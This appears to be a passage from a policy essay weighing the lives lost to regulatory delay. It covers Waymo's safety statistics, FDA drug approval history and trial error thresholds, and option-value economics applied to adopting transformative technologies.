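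Both benchmarks miss crashes that a driverless car contributes to without touching another vehicle. Police records do not list a car that nobody hit, so Waymo leaves out crashes in which its own car made no contact. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymos' own mistakes nearly always came from excessive caution, usually stopping where they should not have. In one case, a Waymo stopped in a lane of US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. A driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. This was one of only two crashes among the 78 in which the Waymo made no contact. Two crashes are too few to change the overall picture, but they show how a comparison designed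 for human drivers can miss a fault typical of driverless cars.

### What the record means for the RAND model

Waymo's cars have become far safer than human drivers without being widely used. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's total up to June 2026 is less than 0.01% of that. An earlier study by Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had an 80% lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers after only 7.1 million miles. So the rapid improvement that Kalra and Groves thought implausible has largely happened, at least for one company on mapped city streets.

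This weakens the case for selling driverless cars that drive only slightly better than people. It also doesn't support keeping them off the road until they are perfect, because Waymo learned partly by carrying passengers in a few places at a time. A small public service seems to have provided much of the learning that Kalra and Groves expected from mass sales, while exposing far fewer people to the early faults.

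Waymo's record also leaves less to gain by waiting longer. The break-even rule shows why, with the reduction in crashes as a rough measure of the reduction in harm. If a car is 10% safer than human drivers and the next version will be 90% safer, launching now does less harm only if the fault lasts less than about 1.1 times as long as the delay. The early car would have to improve almost as soon as the better one was ready. If the car is already 82% safer and the next version will be 95% safer, launching now does less harm if the fault lasts less than about seven times as long as the delay. On total harm alone, it's hard to justify holding back a car with Waymo's record on the streets where it earned that record.

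### What the mileage can show about deaths

RAND's model counts deaths, which are much rarer than injuries. NHTSA estimates that 1.10 people died per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2025. At that rate, about three people would have died over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), made a calculation like Goodall's, but for 95% confidence instead of 99%. They found that 275 million miles without a death would show that a driverless car's death rate is no higher than human drivers'. Human drivers at the time averaged three deaths over that distance, and when three are expected, the chance of seeing none is only 5%.

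Waymo has now driven almost exactly this far, and its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. According to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks robot accidents, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, rode into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. A second vehicle then hit the rider and drove off (Boing Boing, 2025). Waymo's cars do not appear to have caused either crash, but the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit through no fault of their own.

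Once deaths occur, the mileage needed rises steeply. Kalra and Paddock calculated that reliably detecting a 20% improvement on the human death rate would take 11 billion miles of driving. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 500 years to drive that far. Detecting a 20% improvement in the injury rate would take only 161 million miles, because injuries are much more common than deaths. Waymo's improvement is much larger than 20%, so it should take even fewer miles to detect.

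The national death rate isn't quite the right comparison, because it counts each death once, while a fatal collision between two cars involves two vehicles, either of which could have been a Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, excluding freeways. At that rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes.

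Waymo's cars have probably been in two or three fatal crashes, because the company counts only three serious and fatal crashes combined. If average human drivers would have had six fatal crashes, cars that were no safer would have two or fewer about 6% of the time by luck, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, neither result would show that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven enough miles. Veronique de Rugy, who argued in Reason in July 2026 against those trying to slow driverless cars down, also concedes that the counts of serious crashes are small.

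It would still be surprising if cars with a twentieth of the serious crashes had just as many fatal ones, since the same kinds of collisions tend to cause both. If Waymo's cars go on as they have, the evidence on deaths could be fairly clear within a year or two. They drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and human drivers would, on average, have had one more fatal crash over that distance.

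### Changing software and other companies

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that Waymo keeps changing its software and cars, so its older mileage may be weak evidence of how safe its current cars are. *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) also reports Reimer's view that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

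Waymo replies that it tests every new version before release, and that most of its miles are recent. It had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, and it drove more than a third of its total in the first half of 2026. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% at both the start and the end of those six months, so the newest miles must have been about as safe as the older ones. The reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% to 95%. A 95% reduction is a factor of twenty, which would arguably meet Reimer's standard for serious injuries.

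Cars with a good average safety record can still fail in a new way in a new setting. All of these comparisons leave out freeways. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a closed construction zone, a problem that had not shown up in their record on city streets.

Teoh and colleagues say that their results for Waymo may not apply to other companies, or even to cities that Waymo enters later. They could not calculate a crash rate for any other company because, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes, no other company publishes its driverless mileage. Tesla removes nearly all the important details from its crash reports, according to Understanding AI. Apollo Go, a Chinese service, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but China's government does not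 release crash data.

RAND's original question remains open for these companies. A regulator who approved every driverless car based on Waymo's results might approve some that are 10% safer than people and others that are worse. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report their mileage in a standard form. This requirement would cause very little delay compared with most safety rules.

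### Safer than whom?

The average human driver is a low standard for judging the safety of driverless cars. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that it's unfair to compare a new robotaxi, full of safety equipment and driving slowly on good roads, with a population that includes drunk drivers and cars more than 20 years old.

Swiss Re, an insurance company, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern safety features. These features therefore explain very little of the difference.

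Drunk and distracted drivers are harder to remove from the comparison, because nobody records how many miles they drive. They arguably belong in it when estimating how many deaths a delay would cause, because if robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, they replace some drunk drivers too. Kalra and Paddock cite figures linking alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes. But someone who would have driven sober gains less from taking a robotaxi than the average suggests.

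Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty, so fewer of their crashes can injure an occupant. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged worth reporting to the police, 31 involved a car with no one in it. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys are also down by 82%.

A deeper objection is that human driving may be the wrong alternative to compare with driverless cars, because cities can also save lives with lower speed limits, better street design and more public transport. RAND's *The Road to Zero*, a plan for ending road deaths by 2050, lists proven measures such as enforcement, safer roads and lower speeds first, and advanced vehicle technology second. Waymo answers that a society can adopt these measures and driverless cars together, especially as private investors are paying for the cars.

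That reply is fair about money, but the alternatives still affect how many lives are lost to delay. If safer streets cut road deaths by a quarter, each year without driverless cars would lead to about a quarter fewer deaths that the cars could have prevented. A government that holds the cars back can reduce this loss of life by rebuilding its roads in the meantime.

A robotaxi prevents crashes when its passenger would otherwise have driven, but it adds traffic when the passenger would have taken the bus or when it drives empty between trips. By Waymo's figures, its cars have 18% as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, so a robotaxi service would increase injury crashes only if more than about four-fifths of its miles were new traffic. Waymo considers anything close to that much new traffic unrealistic. A much smaller share would still reduce the number of lives saved, so RAND's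 model lets users set how much extra driving the cars will cause.

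## Has slow drug approval cost more lives than it has saved?

Economists were counting the deaths caused by waiting for drugs long before anyone did so for driverless cars. Most of their work concerns the United States. Since 1938, companies there have had to show the FDA that a new drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. The company first tests the drug in trials, usually for years, and the FDA then takes time to review the results.

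Slow review probably did cost more lives than it saved, at least before Congress sped it up in 1992. The case against long trials is weaker, because trials produce the evidence that a drug works. Many estimates of deaths from delay don't separate time spent in trials from time spent in review, so they exaggerate how many lives faster review could have saved.

### Why regulators fear approving a bad drug

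Critics of the FDA argue that officials fear approving a bad drug (a Type I error) more than delaying a good one (a Type II error), because a bad drug's victims are easier to see. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction* quotes an example from Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s, Miller's team was ready to recommend approval of genetically engineered insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the insulin was safe and effective but refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

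The economist Alex Tabarrok, in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), writes that people who die waiting for a drug lie in an "invisible graveyard". People with AIDS were an exception because they were organised, knew which drugs they were waiting for and put public pressure on the FDA.

These incentives make excessive caution likely, but to find out how many lives are lost to it, researchers have to compare the deaths that slow approval causes with the deaths it prevents.

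### Thalidomide and beta blockers

Thalidomide is the best-known argument for caution. Pregnant women in West Germany and elsewhere took this tranquilliser, and about 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severely malformed limbs or other defects. The FDA had postponed its decision and still had not approved the drug when the harm became public in 1961. Gieringer (1985) estimated in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* that approval might have led to another 10,000 to 19,000 casualties in the United States.

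Gieringer, a policy consultant who wanted patients to decide for themselves which drugs to risk, thought the United States had escaped thalidomide largely by luck. Researchers found no sign of the drug's effects in 13 of 22 later animal experiments, so further laboratory tests might not have revealed them. The FDA's delay kept Americans safe because people in other countries were taking the drug in the meantime, and the delay would have revealed nothing if every country had waited.

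Critics of the FDA often cite beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. In November 1981 the agency approved one of them, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks. The FDA estimated that this would save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year, the Wall Street Journal reported. Gieringer multiplied that estimate by two different delays. The study that persuaded the FDA had appeared seven months before approval, and a seven-month delay gives roughly 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. The drug researcher William Wardell had pointed to clinical evidence from as early as 1974, and a seven-year delay gives 45,000 to 70,000.

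Review took only seven months of those seven years. For the rest of that time, the study that persuaded the FDA had not yet appeared. A regulator who accepted the 1974 evidence would have saved many heart patients, but would also have had to accept similar evidence for other drugs, some of which would not have worked.

Both figures also assume that patients would have started taking the drug as soon as the FDA approved it. Gieringer notes that doctors rarely prescribed drugs for high blood pressure until a public education campaign more than a decade after the first approvals. Another beta blocker, propranolol, had been on sale in the United States since 1968. Doctors could legally have prescribed it to prevent second heart attacks, though they were usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses.

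### The 1962 law

Thalidomide led Congress to pass amendments in 1962 that placed controls on drug trials and required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The FDA approved about 50 innovative drugs a year in the late 1950s but only about 17 a year in the late 1960s. By then, doctors abroad were often using new drugs months or years before American doctors could, a gap that critics called the "drug lag".

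In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman made the first major attempt to weigh the costs and benefits of the amendments. He used trends in the drug market to estimate that 41 new drugs a year would have appeared without the law, compared with the 16 that did (Mulligan 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*).

Some of the missing drugs might have been useless, so Peltzman also looked for signs that the law had improved the drugs that remained. If it had, drugs launched after 1962 should have kept their sales better as doctors gained experience with them, but they did not. Drugs that the American Medical Association judged ineffective even had a slightly larger share of sales than before. Peltzman concluded that the law harmed consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. Gieringer reports the totals as $350–450 million in costs and $100 million in benefits.

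Critics replied that the slowdown began months before the amendments took effect, and that fewer new drugs appeared in other countries too. Thalidomide may have made companies more cautious even without a change in the law. These points weaken Peltzman's estimate but do not refute it, because the number of new American drugs also fell by 54% relative to the number in Britain.

Peltzman's measure of benefit is harder to defend because it relies on what people spent on drugs, and people have spent a great deal on worthless medicines. It could also undervalue a cheap drug that saves many lives.

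Gieringer therefore tried to count lives directly. Using death records and the opinions of medical experts, he estimated that new drugs had cut annual deaths by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977, or roughly two to four per 100,000 each year. If every drug had arrived a year late, each year's death rate would have been higher by about that amount, and 37,000 to 76,000 more Americans would have died per decade.

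For comparison, Gieringer listed the worst accidents with new drugs worldwide since 1950. The three largest, including thalidomide, all happened abroad in the 1960s, and each could have caused up to 10,000 deaths or serious injuries in the United States. Even if strict regulation had prevented all three, delaying every drug by a year would probably have done more harm. But the estimate of lives lost depends heavily on experts' guesses about how much of the fall in deaths was due to drugs. It also assumes that a year's delay in approval postpones all later benefits by a year, and Gieringer acknowledged that the actual postponement could be shorter.

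Mulligan revisited Peltzman's question using generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. Doctors already know whether these drugs work, so keeping new makers out does little to protect patients from useless treatment. In 2015 the median generic application took 42 months to approve. Mulligan estimates that easier entry between 2012 and 2020 produced net benefits worth about 1% of the drugs' earlier revenue, mainly through lower prices. Peltzman's estimate for the 1962 law was about 8%. The generic study is strong evidence that some FDA delay is wasteful, but it is little help in deciding how long to test a drug that nobody has used before.

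### Faster review after 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 gives a better test of review time. Under this law, drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and the FDA commits to deadlines. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues studied the effects of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in a paper summarised in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*. They used approval dates and sales to estimate the value of getting drugs sooner, which was equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. To estimate the harm, they considered drugs submitted in the law's first ten years and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Their "extreme upper bound" for the loss was about 56,000 life-years.

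On these figures, faster review did at least three times as much good as harm. But the life-years gained were converted from a dollar estimate, not counted from people who lived longer. The study put the total economic gain at $18–31 billion, so the conversion rate appears to be $100,000 per life-year. That total includes $11–13 billion in extra profit for drug companies. Patients gained $5–19 billion, or 50,000 to 190,000 life-years at the same rate. The lower figure is slightly below the upper bound for harm, so the law still looks beneficial over most of the range, but by a smaller margin.

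The upper bound may also leave out some harm, since it covers only withdrawn drugs. A drug can injure many people and stay on sale with a stronger warning.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, suspected that deadlines were rushing reviewers. The user-fee law gave the FDA six months to review "priority" drugs and twelve, later ten, for most others. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) found that approvals piled up just before these dates. A priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about eight times as likely to be approved that month as one in its fourth month, a peak that did not exist before the law.

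The researchers then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times between 1993 and 2007. The odds that a company would later withdraw the drug for safety reasons were about seven times as high for the deadline group. The odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were about three times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers under pressure spent too little time on the last stages of review, when they settle the label and plan how to manage risks.

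These ratios are based on few drugs. Carpenter published an earlier version of the study in 2008, and the FDA found mistakes in it. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs versus 11, so misclassifying a few could change the result considerably.

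The FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also rejected the later study in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported further errors in the data and said that Carpenter and colleagues had left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, the economists found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. They had an interest in defending their agency, but their objections are serious enough that the link remains unproven.

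Even if the deadline effect is real, it is a reason to avoid rushed decisions more than fast ones. A regulator could hire more reviewers, or allow a few extra weeks for a difficult drug, without going back to 33-month reviews. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines might do more good than harm overall.

### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx shows how much harm a single mistaken approval can do. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in The Lancet in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

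This estimate is hard to reconcile with an upper bound of 56,000 life-years for all the withdrawn drugs together. If a quarter of the 88,000 cases were fatal, and each death took ten years of life, 220,000 life-years were lost to Vioxx alone. If fast review were to blame for that entire loss, it would cancel out much or all of the benefit that Philipson and colleagues attribute to the user-fee law.

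Fast review was probably to blame for only part of the harm from Vioxx. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients found more heart attacks among those taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller. If the review had lasted a year longer, the FDA would have seen this result before deciding. But when the agency did see it in 2000, it left the drug on sale, and in 2002 it added information about the risk to the label. A longer review would have helped only if officials had taken the evidence more seriously before approval than they did afterward.

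Vioxx also suggests that the victims of a bad drug aren't always visible. Heart attacks are common among older people, so a family would have had little reason to blame a painkiller. It took large trials to show the link.

### How much error should a trial allow?

Trials take up most of the time before approval, so the larger question is how strict they should be. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) argue in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* that strictness should depend on the disease, because a patient who will soon die without treatment has less to lose from a useless drug than a patient with a mild illness. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the full calculation in an earlier version with the same title.

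In the model, researchers give the new drug to one group of patients and a placebo or existing treatment to another. They turn the difference in results into a score. On average, a useless drug scores zero and an effective one scores some higher number, s, but luck moves the score up or down. The FDA approves the drug if its score is above a threshold, conventionally 1.96. A useless drug will exceed this threshold 2.5% of the time, which is called the Type I error rate.

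The best threshold is the one that leads to the least expected harm:

1. Assume that the drug has a 50% chance of working and that, if it does not work, it has harmful side effects.
2. Estimate the harm of approving a useless drug. On a scale where 1 is death, Montazerhodjat and Lo use 0.07 per patient, based on national figures for the adverse effects of medical treatment.
3. Estimate the harm of rejecting an effective drug, using the severity of the disease. They add the deaths it causes in a year to the years people live with disability because of it, weighted by how severe the disability is. They then divide by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.
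4. Add the harm done by the trial itself. If the drug is useless, the patients who take it suffer its side effects. If it works, every extra patient in the trial delays it for everyone else.
5. Choose the trial size and threshold that make the expected total as small as possible.

For a trial of a given size, the best threshold is

s/2 − ln(harm of rejecting an effective drug / harm of approving a useless one) / s

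If the two errors are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the threshold is halfway between the average scores of a useless drug and an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, rejecting an effective drug is about ten times as harmful as approving a useless one. With the best trial size, s is 2.83, so the halfway point is 1.42. The second term lowers the threshold by about 0.8, to roughly 0.6. A useless drug will score at least that high by chance more than a quarter of the time.

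| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer | Conventional trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in each group | 1,027 | 2,414 | 1,345 |
| Threshold score | 0.59 | 2.25 | 1.96 |
| Chance of approving a useless drug | 27.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Chance of approving an effective drug | 98.8% | 98.2% | 90% |

The published version gives a best error rate of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. The earlier version covers 25 leading causes of death, and the best error rate is above 2.5% for 20 of them. The conventional rule is too lenient for the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer.

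Suppose companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer, of which 50 work. Conventional trials would lead to the approval of 45 effective drugs and about one useless one. Trials chosen using the model would lead to the approval of 49 effective drugs and 14 useless ones. Four more effective drugs could well be worth 13 more useless ones if patients have no other hope.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that half of all candidate drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if 60% work, the best error rate for pancreatic cancer rises to 51.2%, which means the FDA should approve about half of all ineffective drugs. They do not give results for a lower success rate, but their formulas imply an error rate of about 11% if 30% of candidates work, and about 4% if only 10% do. For a disease on which most earlier drugs have failed, the conventional rule may therefore be close to the best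 one.

Tabarrok argues that the model still leads to too much caution. It takes the supply of drugs as given, but expensive trials discourage companies from developing drugs. It also treats approval as final, although later studies can correct a mistaken approval. A later section examines how often they do.

### Knowledge and trust

Strict trials also help doctors know which drugs work. In the example of 100 drugs, 97% of those approved under the conventional rule are effective, compared with 78% under the rule for pancreatic cancer. Under the second rule, a doctor choosing among the approved drugs would more often pick an ineffective one, even when an effective one was available. The model does not include this harm, because it treats each drug separately.

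Tabarrok suggests that the FDA, like a consumer magazine, could publish its judgement of each drug and let patients and doctors decide. This would keep some of the benefit of trials, but companies pay for large trials mainly because they cannot sell their drugs without them. If they could, they would have less reason to find out whether a drug works, and the FDA would have less to publish.

Approval may also help good drugs reach people sooner. Gieringer, though he opposed mandatory approval, recognised that careful review can increase confidence in a drug and so speed up its use. Mulligan notes that a hasty approval that went wrong could damage the FDA's reputation and make people trust it less in future. He leaves this effect for later research, and the studies of drug lag do not quantify it. The benefit is probably large for trials, which produce evidence, but small for the months an application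 spends waiting for a reviewer.

### Covid vaccines

The approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 showed that governments can shorten the wait without giving up trials. In March, public health officials and the drug industry expected a vaccine to take a year to 18 months. Moderna had finalised the genetic sequence for its vaccine on 13 January, and the FDA authorised its emergency use on 18 December. Operation Warp Speed, the federal government's $20 billion programme, paid companies to manufacture doses while trials were still under way. If a vaccine had failed its trial, the government would have lost money, but nobody outside the trial would have taken it.

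Mulligan estimated the cost of a further six months' delay. At 500,000 American deaths a year, 250,000 people would have died in that time, and a 90% effective vaccine would have saved 225,000 of them. Mulligan valued each life at $2.1 million, a low figure because most victims were old or already ill, which gives a total of $470 billion. Another method includes the cost of precautions people take while waiting, such as closing schools, and gives between $0.7 trillion and $2 trillion.

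The estimate of 225,000 lives is too high as a prediction, because many people refused vaccination and it took months to reach the rest. But even a quarter of that number would be almost ten times the highest estimate for the seven months that the FDA spent on timolol. Delay causes exceptionally many deaths in a pandemic, so the same calculation would not justify approving most drugs as quickly.

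### The FDA's changes in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has recently tried to shorten both clinical trials and its own review. In June 2025 it announced vouchers that promise selected companies a review in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. The vouchers can save at most about a year, and they do not change the trials.

A more important change is to the number of trials the FDA asks for. It traditionally asked for two successful ones, though it often accepted one with supporting evidence. In February 2026, FDA commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, then head of the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products, wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that one trial with supporting evidence would become the default.

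If each trial has a 2.5% error rate, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. An effective drug with a 90% chance of passing each trial has an 81% chance of passing both. Requiring only one trial therefore lets through more good drugs and more bad ones, and can save years if companies would otherwise run the trials one after the other. By Isakov and colleagues' standard, a single trial at 2.5% is still too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. Much will depend on the quality of the supporting evidence.

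The FDA has also issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with what researchers knew beforehand. If a drug has already worked in adults, a trial in children might need fewer patients. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) welcomes the guidance's treatment of earlier knowledge as information instead of personal belief. Using such knowledge openly could shorten trials without making them less reliable, if the earlier evidence is sound. If that evidence is too optimistic, a useless drug is more likely to be approved. Similarly, the recommended error rate for pancreatic cancer rises steeply when researchers assume that more drugs work.

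Faster approvals will show up in the FDA's figures long before any increase in mistakes does. Vioxx was on sale for more than five years before Merck withdrew it, so the safety record of drugs approved under the 2026 rules may not be clear until the 2030s.

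## When is it worth waiting for more information?

The break-even rule treats the yearly harms as known, but regulators usually have to decide while the harms are uncertain. Waiting postpones the benefits, but it may also let regulators find out whether the technology is worth having. The value of waiting for this information depends on whether they could reverse a launch that went badly and whether they can learn about the fault without launching.

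### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s while studying land that nobody could restore after building on it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefit of a project and so justify restricting it.

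Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument as a choice about a piece of land. The owner can preserve or develop it in each of two periods, and development is permanent. By the start of the second period, the owner will know how much each use is worth. Someone who develops the land now has to accept whatever the news turns out to be, whereas someone who preserves it can still decide either way. The value of the news to the owner who waits is

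option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

where E means the average over what might happen. The first term is the average result of choosing after the news, and the second is the result of choosing beforehand on averages alone. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns something can always ignore it. It also does not depend on a dislike of risk.

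Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion about a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including Fisher, did this. Henry's "irreversibility effect" is that people who expect to learn more should commit themselves less today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested this on experimental subjects in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, and their results strongly supported it.

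*Investment under Uncertainty*, by Dixit and Pindyck, applied the same reasoning to firms two decades after Henry. A firm that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a set price. Building the factory uses up the option. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) gives the example of a project that pays $3.20 and costs $3 today, but next year will cost either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Investing today earns 20 cents. A firm that waits will invest only if the cost falls, so it earns $1.20 half the time, or 60 cents on average.

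### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology is good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2. In each of two periods, a good one produces a gain of 10 and a bad one produces a loss of 30, so the average gain per period is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

If regulators cannot reverse a launch, launching now is worth 2 in each period, or 4 in total. If they wait one period while researchers find out whether the technology is good, they gain nothing in that period but then launch only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If they can reverse a launch after one period, launching now is worth 2 in the first period and 8 in the second, or 10 in total.

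But perhaps people can find out only by using the technology. In that case, regulators who wait know no more in the second period than in the first, and launching in the second period is worth 2.

| | Launch now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent launch, research gives the answer | 4 | 8 |
| Reversible launch, research gives the answer | 10 | 8 |
| Permanent launch, only use gives the answer | 4 | 2 |
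| Reversible launch, only use gives the answer | 10 | 2 |

The technology is equally dangerous in every row, but waiting is better in only one. The argument for early acceptance therefore depends on whether anyone can undo the launch and whether the knowledge comes from using the technology or from studying it. Estimates of average harm leave out both facts.

The option value in the top row is 6 by Arrow and Fisher's measure, because regulators who have waited get 8 with the information and would get 2 without it. Dixit and Pindyck's measure compares the 8 with 4, the most regulators could get if they had to decide now, so the option to postpone is worth 4. In general, the two measures agree only when waiting would be best even without the prospect of learning anything, although Fisher argued that they are equivalent. In this example, waiting would not be best without that prospect, because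 it gives up an average gain of 2 in the first period.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the rule that investing is better than waiting when the loss from deferring exceeds the expected value of the information. If the technology had a 0.9 probability of being good, waiting would lose 6 and the information would be worth 3, so a permanent launch would be better. Waiting and launching permanently are equally good when the probability is six in seven, or about 86%.

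Waiting is worth more for a technology that will last. In the original example, a permanent launch is worth 20 over ten periods, while waiting one period for the answer and then choosing is worth 72.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Most launches are partly reversible. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the effects would fade if people stopped causing them and how far people could actively undo them.

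In the example, suppose research gives the answer after one period, but there is a chance r that nobody can then withdraw a bad technology. Launching now is worth 10 − 6r and waiting is worth 8, so launching is better if r is below one third. If regulators can always withdraw the technology, launching is better if withdrawal costs less than 10, which is what a good technology produces in one period. A reliable recall procedure can therefore justify an earlier launch, even if recalls are expensive.

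The legal power to withdraw an approval only helps if someone uses it. The FDA left Vioxx on sale after a trial in 2000 showed warning signs, so that power did not protect patients who took the drug later.

Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who dies waiting for a drug can't benefit when it arrives, so it would be unfair to call waiting the reversible choice just because regulators can still approve the drug later. The example includes such losses in the benefit forgone during the first period. A launch counts as permanent in the example only because regulators can't prevent the next period's harm once they know about it.

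### When only use gives the answer

Pindyck distinguishes uncertainty that disappears with time from uncertainty that disappears only as the work proceeds. Suppose a project pays $2.80 when finished. The first phase costs $1 and has a 50% chance of finishing it. Otherwise, the project needs a second phase costing $4. The average cost of finishing is $3, so the project appears to lose money. But the firm can stop if the project needs the second phase. With that option, it spends $1 for a 50% chance of $2.80, an average profit of 40 cents. Waiting has no value here, because the firm learns nothing until it starts.

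That example relies on being able to stop. Charlier (1997), in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the harder case in which only an irreversible commitment produces information, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. The paper shows that the irreversibility effect can then disappear, as it does in the third row of the table.

Research often gives only partial information. Suppose a period of study has some chance of revealing that a technology is bad, and never makes a good one look bad. In the example, waiting is then better than a permanent launch if that chance is above one in three. A regulator who favours delay should therefore be able to name the studies that would take place and explain why they would probably reveal a bad technology.

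### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies these ideas to technologies such as generative AI, which could raise productivity throughout the economy but might also have many harmful uses. In the paper's model, every sector begins with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur. If it does, the new technology damages every sector that uses it, in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

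A sector should switch when its yearly gain is greater than the product of four things:

- the current probability that a disaster is coming at all
- the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so
- the chance that the sector could not switch back
- the loss, over all later years, from being stuck

Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, while the gain from switching grows as the new technology improves. The sectors with the least to lose should therefore switch first, and the others should follow, usually at an accelerating pace.

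Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology then cannot switch back. On these assumptions, 20 years without a disaster reduce the probability of one to about 8%, and 40 years to about 3%. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

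A better technology should spread more slowly when the damage from misuse exceeds the technology's output. One reason is that people can do more damage by misusing a more capable technology. Another is that most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of the total. When the damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

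The 40- and 60-year figures also depend on the assumption that the two technologies are equally good at the start, so switching gains nothing at first. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, no sector should adopt the slower-growing technology for roughly 18 years. A car that already has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would produce a large gain from the first day, so the same reasoning could justify adopting it much sooner.

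Private companies will tend to adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or creating a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with little potential for harm may adopt it freely while more dangerous ones wait until a set date.

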